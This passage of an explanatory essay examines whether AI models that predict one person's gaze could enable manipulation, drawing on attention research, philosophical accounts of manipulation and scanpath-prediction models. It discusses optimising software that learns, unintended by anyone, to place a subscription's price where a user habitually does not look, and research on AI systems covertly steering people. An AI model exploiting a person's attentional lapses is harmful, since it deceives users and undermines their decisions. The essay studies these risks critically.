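# Manipulation risk from AI models that predict individual attention and perception

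## Attention, perception and the argument for concern

AI models can estimate where people will look on a screen, what they will see in an ambiguous picture and how their brains will respond to a video. Many describe the average viewer, but some adapt to one person. The worry is that whoever holds such a personalized model could manipulate that person by choosing what to show them, changing a belief or a choice while bypassing their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, but a rough starting definition is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor force. The worry grew out of older debates about advertising and online platforms, and adds the idea that a machine could learn one person's habits of looking and seeing well enough to exploit them.

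### Attention and gaze

Attention is the selection of some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. Theorists disagree about why this selection happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* lists accounts that attribute it to the brain's limited capacity, and others that attribute it to the need to keep one course of action coherent. This dispute matters less for manipulation than the simpler distinction between attention that a person directs towards a goal and attention that a display draws.

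Two classic listening experiments, recounted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrate the difference between directing attention and having it captured. In 1953 Colin Cherry played a different stream of speech into each ear and asked listeners to repeat one of them aloud. They could do this, but they took in little of the other stream. In 1959 Neville Moray found that a listener's own name could still capture attention when spoken in the ignored stream. Similarly, a shopper looking for the total price on a screen is directing attention, and a flashing banner pulls it away. Habit also guides attention, but it fits neither description. People who have learned that a certain kind of target brings a large reward tend to look at such targets again later. These learned biases presumably vary from person to person, which is one reason to think that a record of where someone has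 looked could help predict where they will look next.

Perception is what a person thinks they see or hear, as distinct from what is physically in front of them. For example, looking at the same familiar drawing, some people see a duck and others see a rabbit.

Eye movements are the most convenient evidence of visual attention because only the fovea, a small central patch of the retina, gives sharp vision. *Unraveling information processes of decision-making with eye-tracking data* (2024), a review of research on gaze and choice, explains that people therefore have to keep moving their eyes to see detail. The eyes pause on one spot, typically for a fifth to a third of a second, and then jump to the next. Researchers call each pause a fixation, and they call the ordered sequence of a viewer's fixations on a display, with their durations, a scanpath. Most of the jumps are automatic, and few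 people could say where their last three landed, so a gaze record can hold information that the viewer never decided to give.

Gaze is still only a proxy for attention. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) stress in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that researchers infer attention from other things they can measure. People can also attend to something without looking at it. In a test that Michael Posner developed in the 1970s, participants keep their eyes on a central point while a cue, such as an arrow, indicates where a target will probably appear. They do better when the cue is right than when it is wrong, although their eyes have not moved. An eye tracker would record them looking at the central point in both cases.

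People can also look at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The experimenters inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

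Looking at something for a long time also doesn't prove that a person likes it. Hooge and colleagues point out that people dwell on things that are cluttered, faint or hard to understand, too. Which part of an advertisement attracts attention best can depend on whether the analyst measures how many viewers look at it or how quickly they do so. In one example from Hooge and colleagues, 22 of 50 viewers look at one element, after 1.33 seconds on average, and 12 of 50 look at another, after only 0.7 seconds.

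People who fail to notice something may still perceive more of it than the gorilla experiment suggests. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on 25,000 participants. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an unexpected red line appeared off to the side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of this group answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who deny noticing something can evidently have taken in part of it, though this group result does not show what any one participant saw. The finding also makes people's own reports a weak test of whether something influenced them, since someone who says "I never saw the small print" may have taken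 in some of it.

### The typical viewer and the particular one

Viewers of the same picture tend to agree about which regions stand out, especially in their first few eye movements, according to *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*. Edges, colour contrast and motion attract more or less everybody. This agreement makes saliency maps useful. A saliency map shows how likely people are to look at each part of an image, usually averaged over viewers. (Neuroscientists use the same term for a map that they think the brain computes.) Population models, which predict the typical viewer's response, often produce saliency maps. An individual model is fitted or adapted to one person's data and predicts that person's response.

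Suppose two shoppers, Maya and Tom, reach the checkout page of a budget airline. The page has already selected a seat for each of them at extra cost, and the free option of skipping seat selection is in small print at the bottom. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) takes this real design from Harry Brignull, who documents dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users towards choices they would probably not otherwise make. A population model would predict that both shoppers will look at the large photograph and the bright button, and will seldom reach the bottom line. An individual model would also draw on what each of them has looked at before. If Maya habitually reads text and Tom habitually looks at faces, the model might predict that Maya will find the free option, while Tom will look at the smiling passenger in the photograph and miss it. The individual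 gain is how much better an individual model predicts or influences a person than a population model does.

People differ a lot in where they look. According to *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain*, some people fixate faces two to three times more often than others when viewing identical images, and the same is true of text. In *Individual differences in human gaze behavior generalize from faces to objects*, Broda and de Haas (2024) analysed more than a million fixations from hundreds of observers and found that people who look nearer the eyes of a face also look higher up on inanimate objects. Gaze is also linked to perception. *Individual gaze predicts individual scene descriptions* connects where people look with how they describe what they saw, and cites twin studies suggesting that looking habits are partly heritable.

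None of this establishes how much individual predictions improve on predictions for an average viewer. Viewers with very different habits can still respond alike to a page dominated by one large button.

### The argument in five links

The argument for concern gets from prediction to manipulation in five steps.

1. Measurement: a system measures or infers one person's attention.
2. Individual prediction: it predicts that person's response to a new display better than a population model would.
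3. Influence: it selects or generates a display that changes a belief or a choice.
4. Bypassing: the change goes around the person's reasoning.
5. Scale: this happens to many people, for someone else's benefit.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold, and the whole argument is at most as probable as its least probable step. But there can still be harm if a step fails. The airline's page, for example, may well mislead travellers without modelling any of them. If individual prediction added nothing, the page would be just as objectionable, but for reasons that have little to do with AI models of individuals.

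Measurement fails if the signal is too noisy or if gaze doesn't match attention, as happened with the radiologists. A laptop camera might place Tom's gaze on the wrong line of the page. Tests of eye-tracking accuracy and technical documents that reveal what a product collects can help show whether measurement works. A system doesn't strictly need a camera, since it could try to infer attention from scrolling and pauses.

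The relevant evidence for individual prediction comes from benchmarks. Researchers fit a model to some of a person's data, test it on images not used in the fitting, and compare it with a population model on the same images. The score means little without this comparison, because a model that predicts a person's next fixation nine times out of ten has gained nothing from that person's data if a population model does equally well.

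Forecasting a response is also different from causing one. People tend to choose the option they looked at longer, or last, but they also look longer at what they already find attractive, so the association alone does not show whether looking affects choosing. *Unraveling information processes of decision-making with eye-tracking data* cites several experiments in which researchers varied how long each option stayed in view, and participants tended to choose the one that stayed longer. This is some evidence that looking does affect choosing. To support the argument for concern, an experiment or a persuasion trial needs an additional comparison group that sees a display picked by a population model. Without that group, researchers cannot tell whether knowledge of the individual made any difference.

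Whether an influence bypasses someone's reasoning is partly a philosophical question, so measurement alone cannot settle it. Suppose the airline had used its model of Tom to move the free option to where he would see it. It would have steered his attention and changed his choice, but it would also have helped him to reason. Evidence can still narrow the question by showing whether people realise that something influenced them, whether explaining the trick removes its effect, and whether they stand by their choice afterwards.

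A laboratory result cannot establish the scale at which a system operates or whose interests it serves. A team with a well-calibrated eye tracker might demonstrate the first four links on a few dozen volunteers without showing whether any company does the same to its customers. Finding that out requires examining what data companies' products gather, what they optimise and who pays for the result.

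### Where the argument came from

The parts of the argument come from legal scholars and ethicists writing about online data, mostly clicks, locations and conversations.

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung started from the nudge, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had popularised in 2008. A nudge predictably alters behaviour by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them or significantly changing economic incentives. Placing the salad in front of the lasagne is a static nudge. Yeung contrasted a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps. Google Maps suggests a route to each driver and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position and live traffic data.

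A hypernudge, in Yeung's sense, is personalised and continuously updated, like Google Maps. Yeung described three flows of data that drive it. A person's behaviour changes the choices they see next. Data also goes back to the designer, who can store it and reuse it for other purposes. Trends across the whole population refine what each individual sees. A single Facebook algorithm can affect millions of users at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time. Yeung objected that many nudges deliberately bypass rational decision-making and exploit its weaknesses, and that hypernudges do so inside algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect.

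That account already contains most of the five links, with individual prediction the least developed. Yeung also called hypernudges extremely powerful, but inferred this from their networked, dynamic and pervasive design. The claim needs more support, because the design doesn't establish how large the effect is.

In *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) later narrowed the term hypernudge to a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. He argued that personalisation alone is not enough. For example, one project needed only a short computer script to send American high school students different text messages according to how far each had got with a financial aid form. On Mills's definition, a photograph that an airline picked once to suit Tom would be a personalised nudge, while a page that kept rearranging itself as Tom's eyes moved would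 be a hypernudge.

Tegan Cohen, also a legal scholar, argues that the danger lies in AI finding and exploiting weaknesses in an individual's perception, attention and decision-making. Cohen was criticising a draft European ban on AI systems that use subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly for anyone to see. The evidence that subliminal messages persuade people is mixed, and Cohen thinks AI adds little to them. The airline page, for example, is hard to call subliminal because anyone who attends to the free option can read it, yet the page relies on travellers not attending. Cohen suggests that machine learning could tailor such a page to each visitor's lapses in attention.

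Cohen argues that although human manipulators have always known their victims' weaknesses, machine learning finds them systematically, adjusts as the person responds, delivers tailored appeals in great volume and at great speed, and does not tire. Tailoring also makes manipulation less likely to be exposed, because people who each see different appeals cannot easily compare them. Cohen's real-world example is weaker than the reasoning. In a pitch document leaked in 2017, Facebook's Australian arm advertised an ability to infer when young users felt stressed or anxious. The company denied targeting people on that basis, and a sales pitch is poor evidence that the method worked.

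The economic part of the argument is more recent. In December 2024 Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, two researchers at Cambridge, published an essay on what they called the intention economy. Advertisers already buy people's attention, now or for some future date. Chaudhary and Penn foresee a market in which companies bid to shape what people are planning to do. In their example, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes, an AI assistant recalls that its user felt overworked and offers to book a film ticket the two had discussed. Brokered bids lie behind the offer, and the assistant fits its wording to the user's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery. (The phrase once had nearly the opposite meaning: in downes.ca's *Where the Intention Economy Beats the Attention Economy*, it stands for a market in which sellers respond to intentions that customers state for themselves.)

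Chaudhary and Penn conceded that their intention economy was still "more aspiration than reality". The signs they collected, which the University of Cambridge summarises, include a 2023 request from OpenAI for data that expresses human intention, and Apple tools from 2024 that help apps to predict what a user might do next. These signs show that companies want to forecast intentions, but not that the forecasts change anybody's mind. *Conversable Economist* only partly accepts that any of this is new, and points to Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, which described the manipulation of consumers' desires in 1957. The data that Chaudhary and Penn emphasise is also mostly language, both what people tell a chatbot and how they phrase it. Gaze data would matter only if it revealed something about a person that their words and clicks had not.

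## When philosophers count an influence as manipulation

The fourth link in the argument for concern is that the influence bypasses a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to do this and about how else to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats which influences are manipulative and what makes them wrong as separate questions. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden has manipulated the terrorist, but few people would say the interrogator should not have done it. Many philosophers therefore treat manipulation as wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it.

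Suppose a shop sells coffee by subscription at £5 for the first month and £25 a month after that. Its model predicts that one customer, Ana, overlooks text at the lower left of a screen, so the shop prints the renewal price there, in ordinary type. Ana sees the £5, compares it with what she pays now, and signs up. She would have declined if she had noticed the £25. Nothing on the page is false, and most other customers would have seen the price.

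### Four accounts

The most familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine, by making someone buy a drink without deliberating. But hardly any real influence works like that. The target of a guilt trip still deliberates. Ana deliberated too, and drew a sensible conclusion from the figure she had seen, so nothing literally bypassed her reasoning. One could loosen the definition to cover every non-rational influence, but then graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to a job interview would also count as manipulation.

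Some philosophers hold that manipulation works against reason but doesn't have to bypass it. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and use those people's own reasoning to do it. This fits Ana's case well, because the shop's plan needed her to compare prices competently, using a figure that would mislead her. It remains unclear which reasons matter. Price is relevant to Ana's choice on almost any view of reasons. But if a car advert draws attention to the styling and away from the emissions, whether it interferes with a buyer's response to reasons depends on whether moral reasons count along with self-interested ones.

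If Renzo is right, the fourth link is better understood as interfering with reasoning than as bypassing it. An experimenter who looked only for unconscious influence would miss what happened to Ana.

A second account treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden, in this sense, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Ana could have found the price by glancing down, but she couldn't easily have found out why it was there.

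Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and his colleagues think not, because smokers understand roughly why the warnings are there. Ana presumably assumed that the shop had not arranged its page around the places where she doesn't look, so on this account the shop manipulated her.

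Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can also be overt. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her trip to New York will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels guilty enough to cancel. In one of Klenk's own examples, Zaire, who works in online marketing and has never planned to have children, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

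Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply to cases of this kind with the example of friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. They argue that the friends have coerced her if the temptation is irresistible, and have persuaded her with a bad reason if she could have resisted but didn't. Either way, she knew what she was reacting to, and the decision was hers. This is more convincing for a single evening of martinis than for Zaire, who doesn't know how far each advert has moved her, despite her expertise. But a defender of the hidden-influence account could take that as a sign that part of the influence on Zaire was hidden.

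Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about Zaire. If manipulation has to stay hidden, then whether the shop manipulated Ana depends on where she happens to look. If a fly lands on the lower left of her screen and she notices the price, the shop hasn't manipulated her, although it has done exactly the same thing. Klenk adds that the account encourages governments to teach the public to be more alert, which is often easier politically than restraining the manipulators. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can answer much of this objection because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to succeed. By that definition, the shop's layout is a manipulative practice even if Ana notices the price.

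Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation is based on the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these norms. Noggle included attention, which falls short when someone attends too much to a thing that matters less for the choice at hand. This closely fits Ana, who looked at the picture of the coffee and formed a false belief about its cost. Noggle originally judged whether people fell short by the manipulator's own standards, so a designer who sincerely thought that customers ought to study the photograph would not be manipulating them. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the mistaken designer would also count as manipulating customers.

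Nagging is a problem for this account. A teenager who nags for a new phone may not cause the parent any false belief or unsuitable emotion, but most people would call the nagging manipulative. In 2025 Noggle answered that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this answer will convince anyone. I suspect it won't cover every case, since a parent who buys the phone to get a quiet evening may have made a sound judgement.

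Another counterexample is closer to Ana's situation because it depends on what a person happens to see. Your friends know that you worry about your weight and plan to spend the evening drinking. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call this manipulation, even though the articles may be accurate and you chose better by your own standards. Noggle's account seems not to count it as manipulation, because nobody made you fall short of a norm.

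Klenk's own proposal concerns the influencer's attitude. Manipulators want somebody to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested lazy people rather than a trickster who plans everything. The shop chose the lower left because it expected more sales, and would have done so whether or not that spot helped Ana see a reason to subscribe. On this view, the shop acted manipulatively even if she noticed the price.

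Under this broad definition, parents manipulate a toddler when they get the child into a coat without explaining the weather, and officials manipulate people when they set a helpful default because defaults work. Klenk accepts both results, and also that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, because on this view calling an influence manipulation does not criticize it. Showing that the shop did anything wrong therefore requires a separate argument.

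The definition also has a gap that matters in Ana's case. It mentions reasons for doing what the manipulator wants, whereas a high renewal price is a reason not to. The shop could have carefully explained the merits of its coffee and still buried the price. It would then have cared about revealing reasons if its method was the whole page, but not if its method was the placement of the price. The definition needs a rule for deciding what counts as the method.

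### Three changes to the case

Suppose a banner tells Ana that the shop arranges the page using predictions of where she looks, and she reads it but still misses the price. In a second case, the subscription would save Ana money, but the shop buries the price because it expects the price to put her off. In a third, the shop told its software only to increase subscriptions. The software tested many layouts on many customers and ended up showing Ana the one with the price at the lower left, which nobody at the shop had asked for or knew about.

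| Is it manipulation? | Original case | The shop discloses the tailoring | The deal helps Ana | An optimiser finds the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or impairing reason | Yes, if impairing is enough | Yes | Yes | No, on versions that require intent |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Depends on what the banner explains | Yes | No, because nobody meant to hide anything |
| Falling short of norms | Yes | Yes | Yes for Noggle, doubtful for Barnhill | No, because nobody attempted it |
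| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, though perhaps permissibly | Yes, if the shop didn't care how sales rose |

Disclosure makes the most difference on the hidden-influence account, though even there a vague banner may not be enough. Ana might take "arranged for you" as the description of a service. If the banner said that the price is at the lower left because she doesn't look there, she would look. Zaire, by contrast, is influenced by her adverts even though she understands them. Disclosure should therefore do more against influences that depend on people overlooking something than against those that depend on appeal.

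Barnhill, like Noggle, thinks that manipulators make people fall short of ideals, but adds that they do so in ways that are typically, or likely, against those people's interests. In the helpful version, the good deal on coffee makes it doubtful that the influence is against the person's interests. Renzo would still object, because on Renzo's view someone who manipulates you for your own benefit imposes an end on you, even when the end is your happiness, and does not treat you as free to decide whether to pursue it.

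The optimiser is the hardest case to classify and probably the most realistic of the three, since a company that wants more sales doesn't need to write an instruction to hide the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that the software manipulates anyone, say that the software manipulates in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people. Marcia Baron had already argued that human manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how, which fairly describes the shop. Klenk's account gives a similar result. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* extends the concern to generative AI, since people who mean no harm may unwittingly manipulate others with it.

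### The objection that all design directs attention

Designers have to put something in the lower left of every screen. Defenders of nudges make the same point about doctors, who must describe an operation by either its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate, and must put one first if they give both. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear about survival. Defenders of nudges argue that if no presentation is neutral, deliberately choosing one can't be manipulative.

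The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and will inevitably bump into other passengers. Jones bumps one of them, a rival for the job, out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump.

The analogy supports the complaint against the shop, but it doesn't show that directing attention is wrong in itself. Most bumps on a crowded train are innocent, and so are most layouts. Jones's bump was wrong because of what Jones was trying to do to the rival, and the complaint against the shop is similarly that it chose the spot because Ana would miss it. The shop could have used the same prediction to help her, as the airline does when it moves its free option to where Tom will look.

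Being able to model an individual also weakens a company's excuse that some influence was inevitable. A shop that knows nothing about Ana can say that it had to print the price somewhere and used the same corner for everyone. Once the shop can predict that she will miss the price there, leaving it there is also a choice, so some companies might prefer not to have such predictions.

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy argues that nudges don't bypass reasoning. Critics and defenders of nudges mostly agree that they do, and disagree about whether this matters. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action or a belief, and a reasoning mechanism is one whose function is to respond to such considerations according to their real force. Such a mechanism can be fast and unconscious. Levy argues that well-designed nudges make genuine considerations salient to such mechanisms,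 and so give people reasons. Withholding them may even threaten people's autonomy.

Levy gives the example of ballot papers, where the candidate at the top gets a small advantage. One estimate puts Australia's "donkey vote", from people who simply number the candidates from top to bottom, at 0.7% of the total. Being first on the list is a bad cue because it is no reason to vote for someone, but Levy argues that a mechanism can respond to a bad cue on one occasion and still have the function of responding to good ones. *Nudges in a post-truth world* proposes that a process is a proper part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Giving more weight to some sources of testimony than to others plausibly passes this test.

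Not everyone accepts this. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* observes that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria gives people no information about whether it is healthy. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes the worry that triggering a person's disposition to use a particular mental shortcut can undermine their ability to reason well. Geoff Keeling argued that even nudges designed to make people more receptive to evidence fail to respect their autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replied that Keeling had shown at most that certain uses of such nudges may threaten autonomy in certain circumstances.

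Even if Levy's argument succeeds, it doesn't defend the coffee shop. People reasonably expect a page to make important things easy to see, as a shop does when it puts the price next to the "subscribe" button, and Ana's shop took advantage of that expectation. But I think Levy does establish that an influence on attention can be quick, unnoticed and still respectful of reason, so evidence that a display steered someone's eyes isn't enough to show that anything went wrong.

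### Rights to attention and mental integrity

If the shop wronged Ana, it may have violated one of her rights. In 2025 Sunstein proposed a legal right against manipulation and applied it to AI, deepfakes and "sludge", which is friction deliberately added to make an option hard to choose. Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. Philosophers have also become interested in a right to mental integrity, which would protect the mind from interference somewhat as bodily integrity protects the body. A narrower right to attention would protect a person's control over what they attend to.

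A right to attention would explain, as harm does not, why the shop seems to have used Ana's lapses against her even if the subscription saves her money or she cancels before paying. With such a right, she could complain without proving a loss.

It is hard to decide how far the right would reach. A right against everything that draws people's attention uninvited would be absurd, since it would cover shop windows and fire alarms. A right only against exploiting people's known lapses is more plausible, but it starts to look like a right against manipulation, and applying it would raise the same disputes about intent and hiddenness.

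Sophie Gibert's "reductive view" makes this more pressing. Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some independent right, never just because it is manipulation. Perhaps Ana had a right to learn the price before she agreed to it, or a right not to have the shop use her viewing habits in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gibert has to find such a right behind every clearly wrongful case, and that people must have other grounds for believing in it. A right to attention devised only to explain why manipulation is wrong would not qualify.

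Other critics doubt that there is so much to protect. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all of it, since falling in love often involves a good deal. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because it smooths over so much awkwardness between people. Both may be right about courtship and social occasions. But Patricia Greenspan has suggested that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship, and lovers have different terms from a shop and its customers. Ana did not agree to let the shop try to stop her from seeing the price.

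### Systems without clear intentions

Computer scientists need definitions they can apply to software. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) focus on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They describe it along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive exists if influencing a person would increase the reward that the system receives in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. In Ana's case the path is short:

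layout → whether Ana notices the renewal price → whether she subscribes → reward

A path like this doesn't guarantee that the system will exploit it. The software may have too little data about Ana, or may settle on another layout that also sells coffee. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, meaning that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. One promising test is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. If Ana started reading the lower left of her screen and the software moved the price in response, and kept doing so as her habits changed, it would be hard to call the original layout an accident.

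Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, while people who know and don't assent are being coerced. Klenk's Zaire fits neither group well, since she never agreed to the adverts and nobody is forcing her to do anything. Covertness is also hard to measure. People may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can itself encourage them to say yes. They can also under-report what they noticed, as with the "unnoticed" red line in the experiments by Nartker and colleagues.

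Establishing harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a news feed, this quickly becomes political, because someone has to decide what a person's opinions would have been without the feed and whether the difference is bad. Ana's case is easier because the obvious comparison is a page showing both prices side by side, and her belief about the cost is false. Some researchers avoid the issue by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a tutoring program would be manipulating a student by choosing the order of their maths exercises.

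Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four dimensions into a single definition, because requiring any one of them causes problems. Leaving out intent also causes a problem, since a harmful layout that the software tried once at random would then count as manipulation. Other papers are less cautious. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the phrase "purposefully manipulative" in European law, while warning that covertness can be a misleading proxy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a way of alerting chatbot users to manipulation, still defines it as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. The hidden-influence account is evidently still in use despite its counterexamples, at least among people who build systems.

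*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides the harms of persuasion into outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, and process harms, which come from how the persuasion worked. A chatbot might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm without a process harm. When the shop hides the price of a subscription that suits Ana, the process is harmful even though the outcome is not.

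El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, focus on the process of manipulation rather than its outcomes. AI companies already have rules against outcomes such as self-harm, but many outcomes depend on the person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulation harms autonomy than they do about which outcomes are bad for someone. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI system's output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage that person's decision-making. Although Daniel Susser is a co-author, this working definition mentions neither intent nor hiddenness, so it can cover the optimiser's layout, which nobody intended. The paper is mainly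 about text, but it also counts an interface's arrangement of choices as manipulative if it exploits biases to conceal the most relevant information or distract people from it.

They rank personalisation as the mechanism with the lowest risk of harm, below deception, emotional pressure and the arrangement of choices. Telling a hurried traveller that the train is fast, and an environmentally minded one that it is clean, gives each of them a relevant reason. But personalisation can make manipulative methods more effective, as when a system directs frightening messages at anxious people. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum similarly hold that targeting makes manipulation worse but does not make an influence manipulative. On both views, predicting where Ana looks does not in itself wrong her. The prediction matters because the shop can use it to find where concealment will work, and how much it matters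 depends on the individual gain. One could measure this by asking subscribers who saw individually fitted pages, and subscribers who saw pages fitted to the average person, what they will pay next month. This would not require deciding whether the subscription is good for anybody.

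## How well models predict where one person looks

The coffee shop could exploit Ana's viewing habits only if she tended to overlook the lower left of a screen and a model could learn that she did. Psychologists have good evidence that people have stable viewing habits. Models that learn these habits predict a person's gaze better than models of the average viewer, but so far only slightly.

### Stable habits and their limits

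The main evidence comes from *Individual differences in visual salience vary along semantic dimensions* (de Haas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2019), a study of more than 100 adults who looked freely at hundreds of everyday scenes. How strongly each person tended to look at faces, text and some other kinds of object stayed much the same across images and days, and this tendency affected even the first fixation after a picture appeared. Samples from three countries showed the same pattern.

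Linka and de Haas (2020), in *OSIEshort*, repeated the test with 103 people. Participants spent between 28% and 53% of their object-viewing time on faces, and between 8% and 21% on text. When the researchers split the images into random halves, people's face-viewing in one half correlated with that in the other at 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Forty pictures shown for two seconds each were enough to estimate how strongly someone leans towards faces and text.

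These habits concern kinds of object, though, not areas of the screen, so the shop would have better evidence for predicting that Ana skips text than that she skips the lower left. The participants were also looking at photographs without having to decide anything, unlike a shopper comparing prices.

A person's viewing varies from one occasion to the next, which limits how accurate any model can be. In the 2019 study, people's viewing habits on one day correlated with their habits on another day at 0.84 for text but only 0.68 for objects that appear to be moving, even with 700 images. Abawi, Fu and Wermter (2024), in *Unified Dynamic Scanpath Predictors Outperform Individually Trained Neural Models*, note that a person's scanpath, the path their eyes take, can also change between viewings of the same scene. Even a perfect model of Ana would therefore sometimes be wrong about her next fixation.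 A benchmark that shows each person each image only once can't be used to measure how often this happens, because it can't separate Ana's variability from the model's failure to learn her habits.

### From an image to a scanpath

Most recent scanpath models build up their prediction one fixation at a time:

1. A neural network converts the image into a grid of numbers that describe what each region contains, such as an edge, a face or some lettering.
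2. The model combines this grid with the fixations it has predicted so far. It often starts from the centre, because experimenters usually ask participants to look there before the picture appears.
3. It produces a probability map, which gives the chance that the next fixation will land on each part of the image. Many models also predict how long the fixation will last.
4. It draws a fixation from the map, adds it to the list and goes back to step 2.

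If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the first three fixations, the probability of the whole sequence is

P(f₁, f₂, f₃ | image) = P(f₁ | image) × P(f₂ | image, f₁) × P(f₃ | image, f₁, f₂)

A saliency map leaves out how each fixation depends on earlier ones. It can show that a photograph and a price both attract attention, but not that people usually look at the price second.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EyeFormer*, trained such a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out different outputs and adjusts itself to make the high-scoring ones more likely. EyeFormer generates a complete scanpath and receives this reward:

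reward = −(distance from a real viewer's scanpath) + (total saliency of the places visited)

The researchers calculated the distance with dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence against the other until similar fixations line up, then adds up the remaining differences in position and duration. A predicted path that reaches the right places slightly late therefore receives only a small penalty. The saliency term rewards fixations on eye-catching places, but not those close to an earlier predicted fixation, so the model gains nothing by staying on one spot. Without the matching term, the average distance in position from real scanpaths rose from 4.07 to 5.28.

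### Adapting the model to one viewer

A personalised model needs one more input, a short list of numbers that represents one viewer's habits, usually called an observer embedding or viewer embedding. Nobody decides in advance what each number means. Training adjusts each viewer's numbers to make the predictions for that viewer more accurate, so if a viewer tends to look at faces, their embedding should come to raise the predicted probability that they look at faces.

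Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Average*, named the task individualized scanpath prediction and added embeddings to two existing models. Their method first uses the embedding to pick out regions of the image that are likely to interest this viewer. It uses the embedding again at the end, when the model has produced four candidate maps for the next fixation, A₁ to A₄, and has to blend them:

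final map = β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + β₃A₃ + β₄A₄

The weights β₁ to β₄ depend partly on the viewer. If one map happened to highlight faces and another text, Tom's final map would draw more on the face map and Maya's more on the text map.

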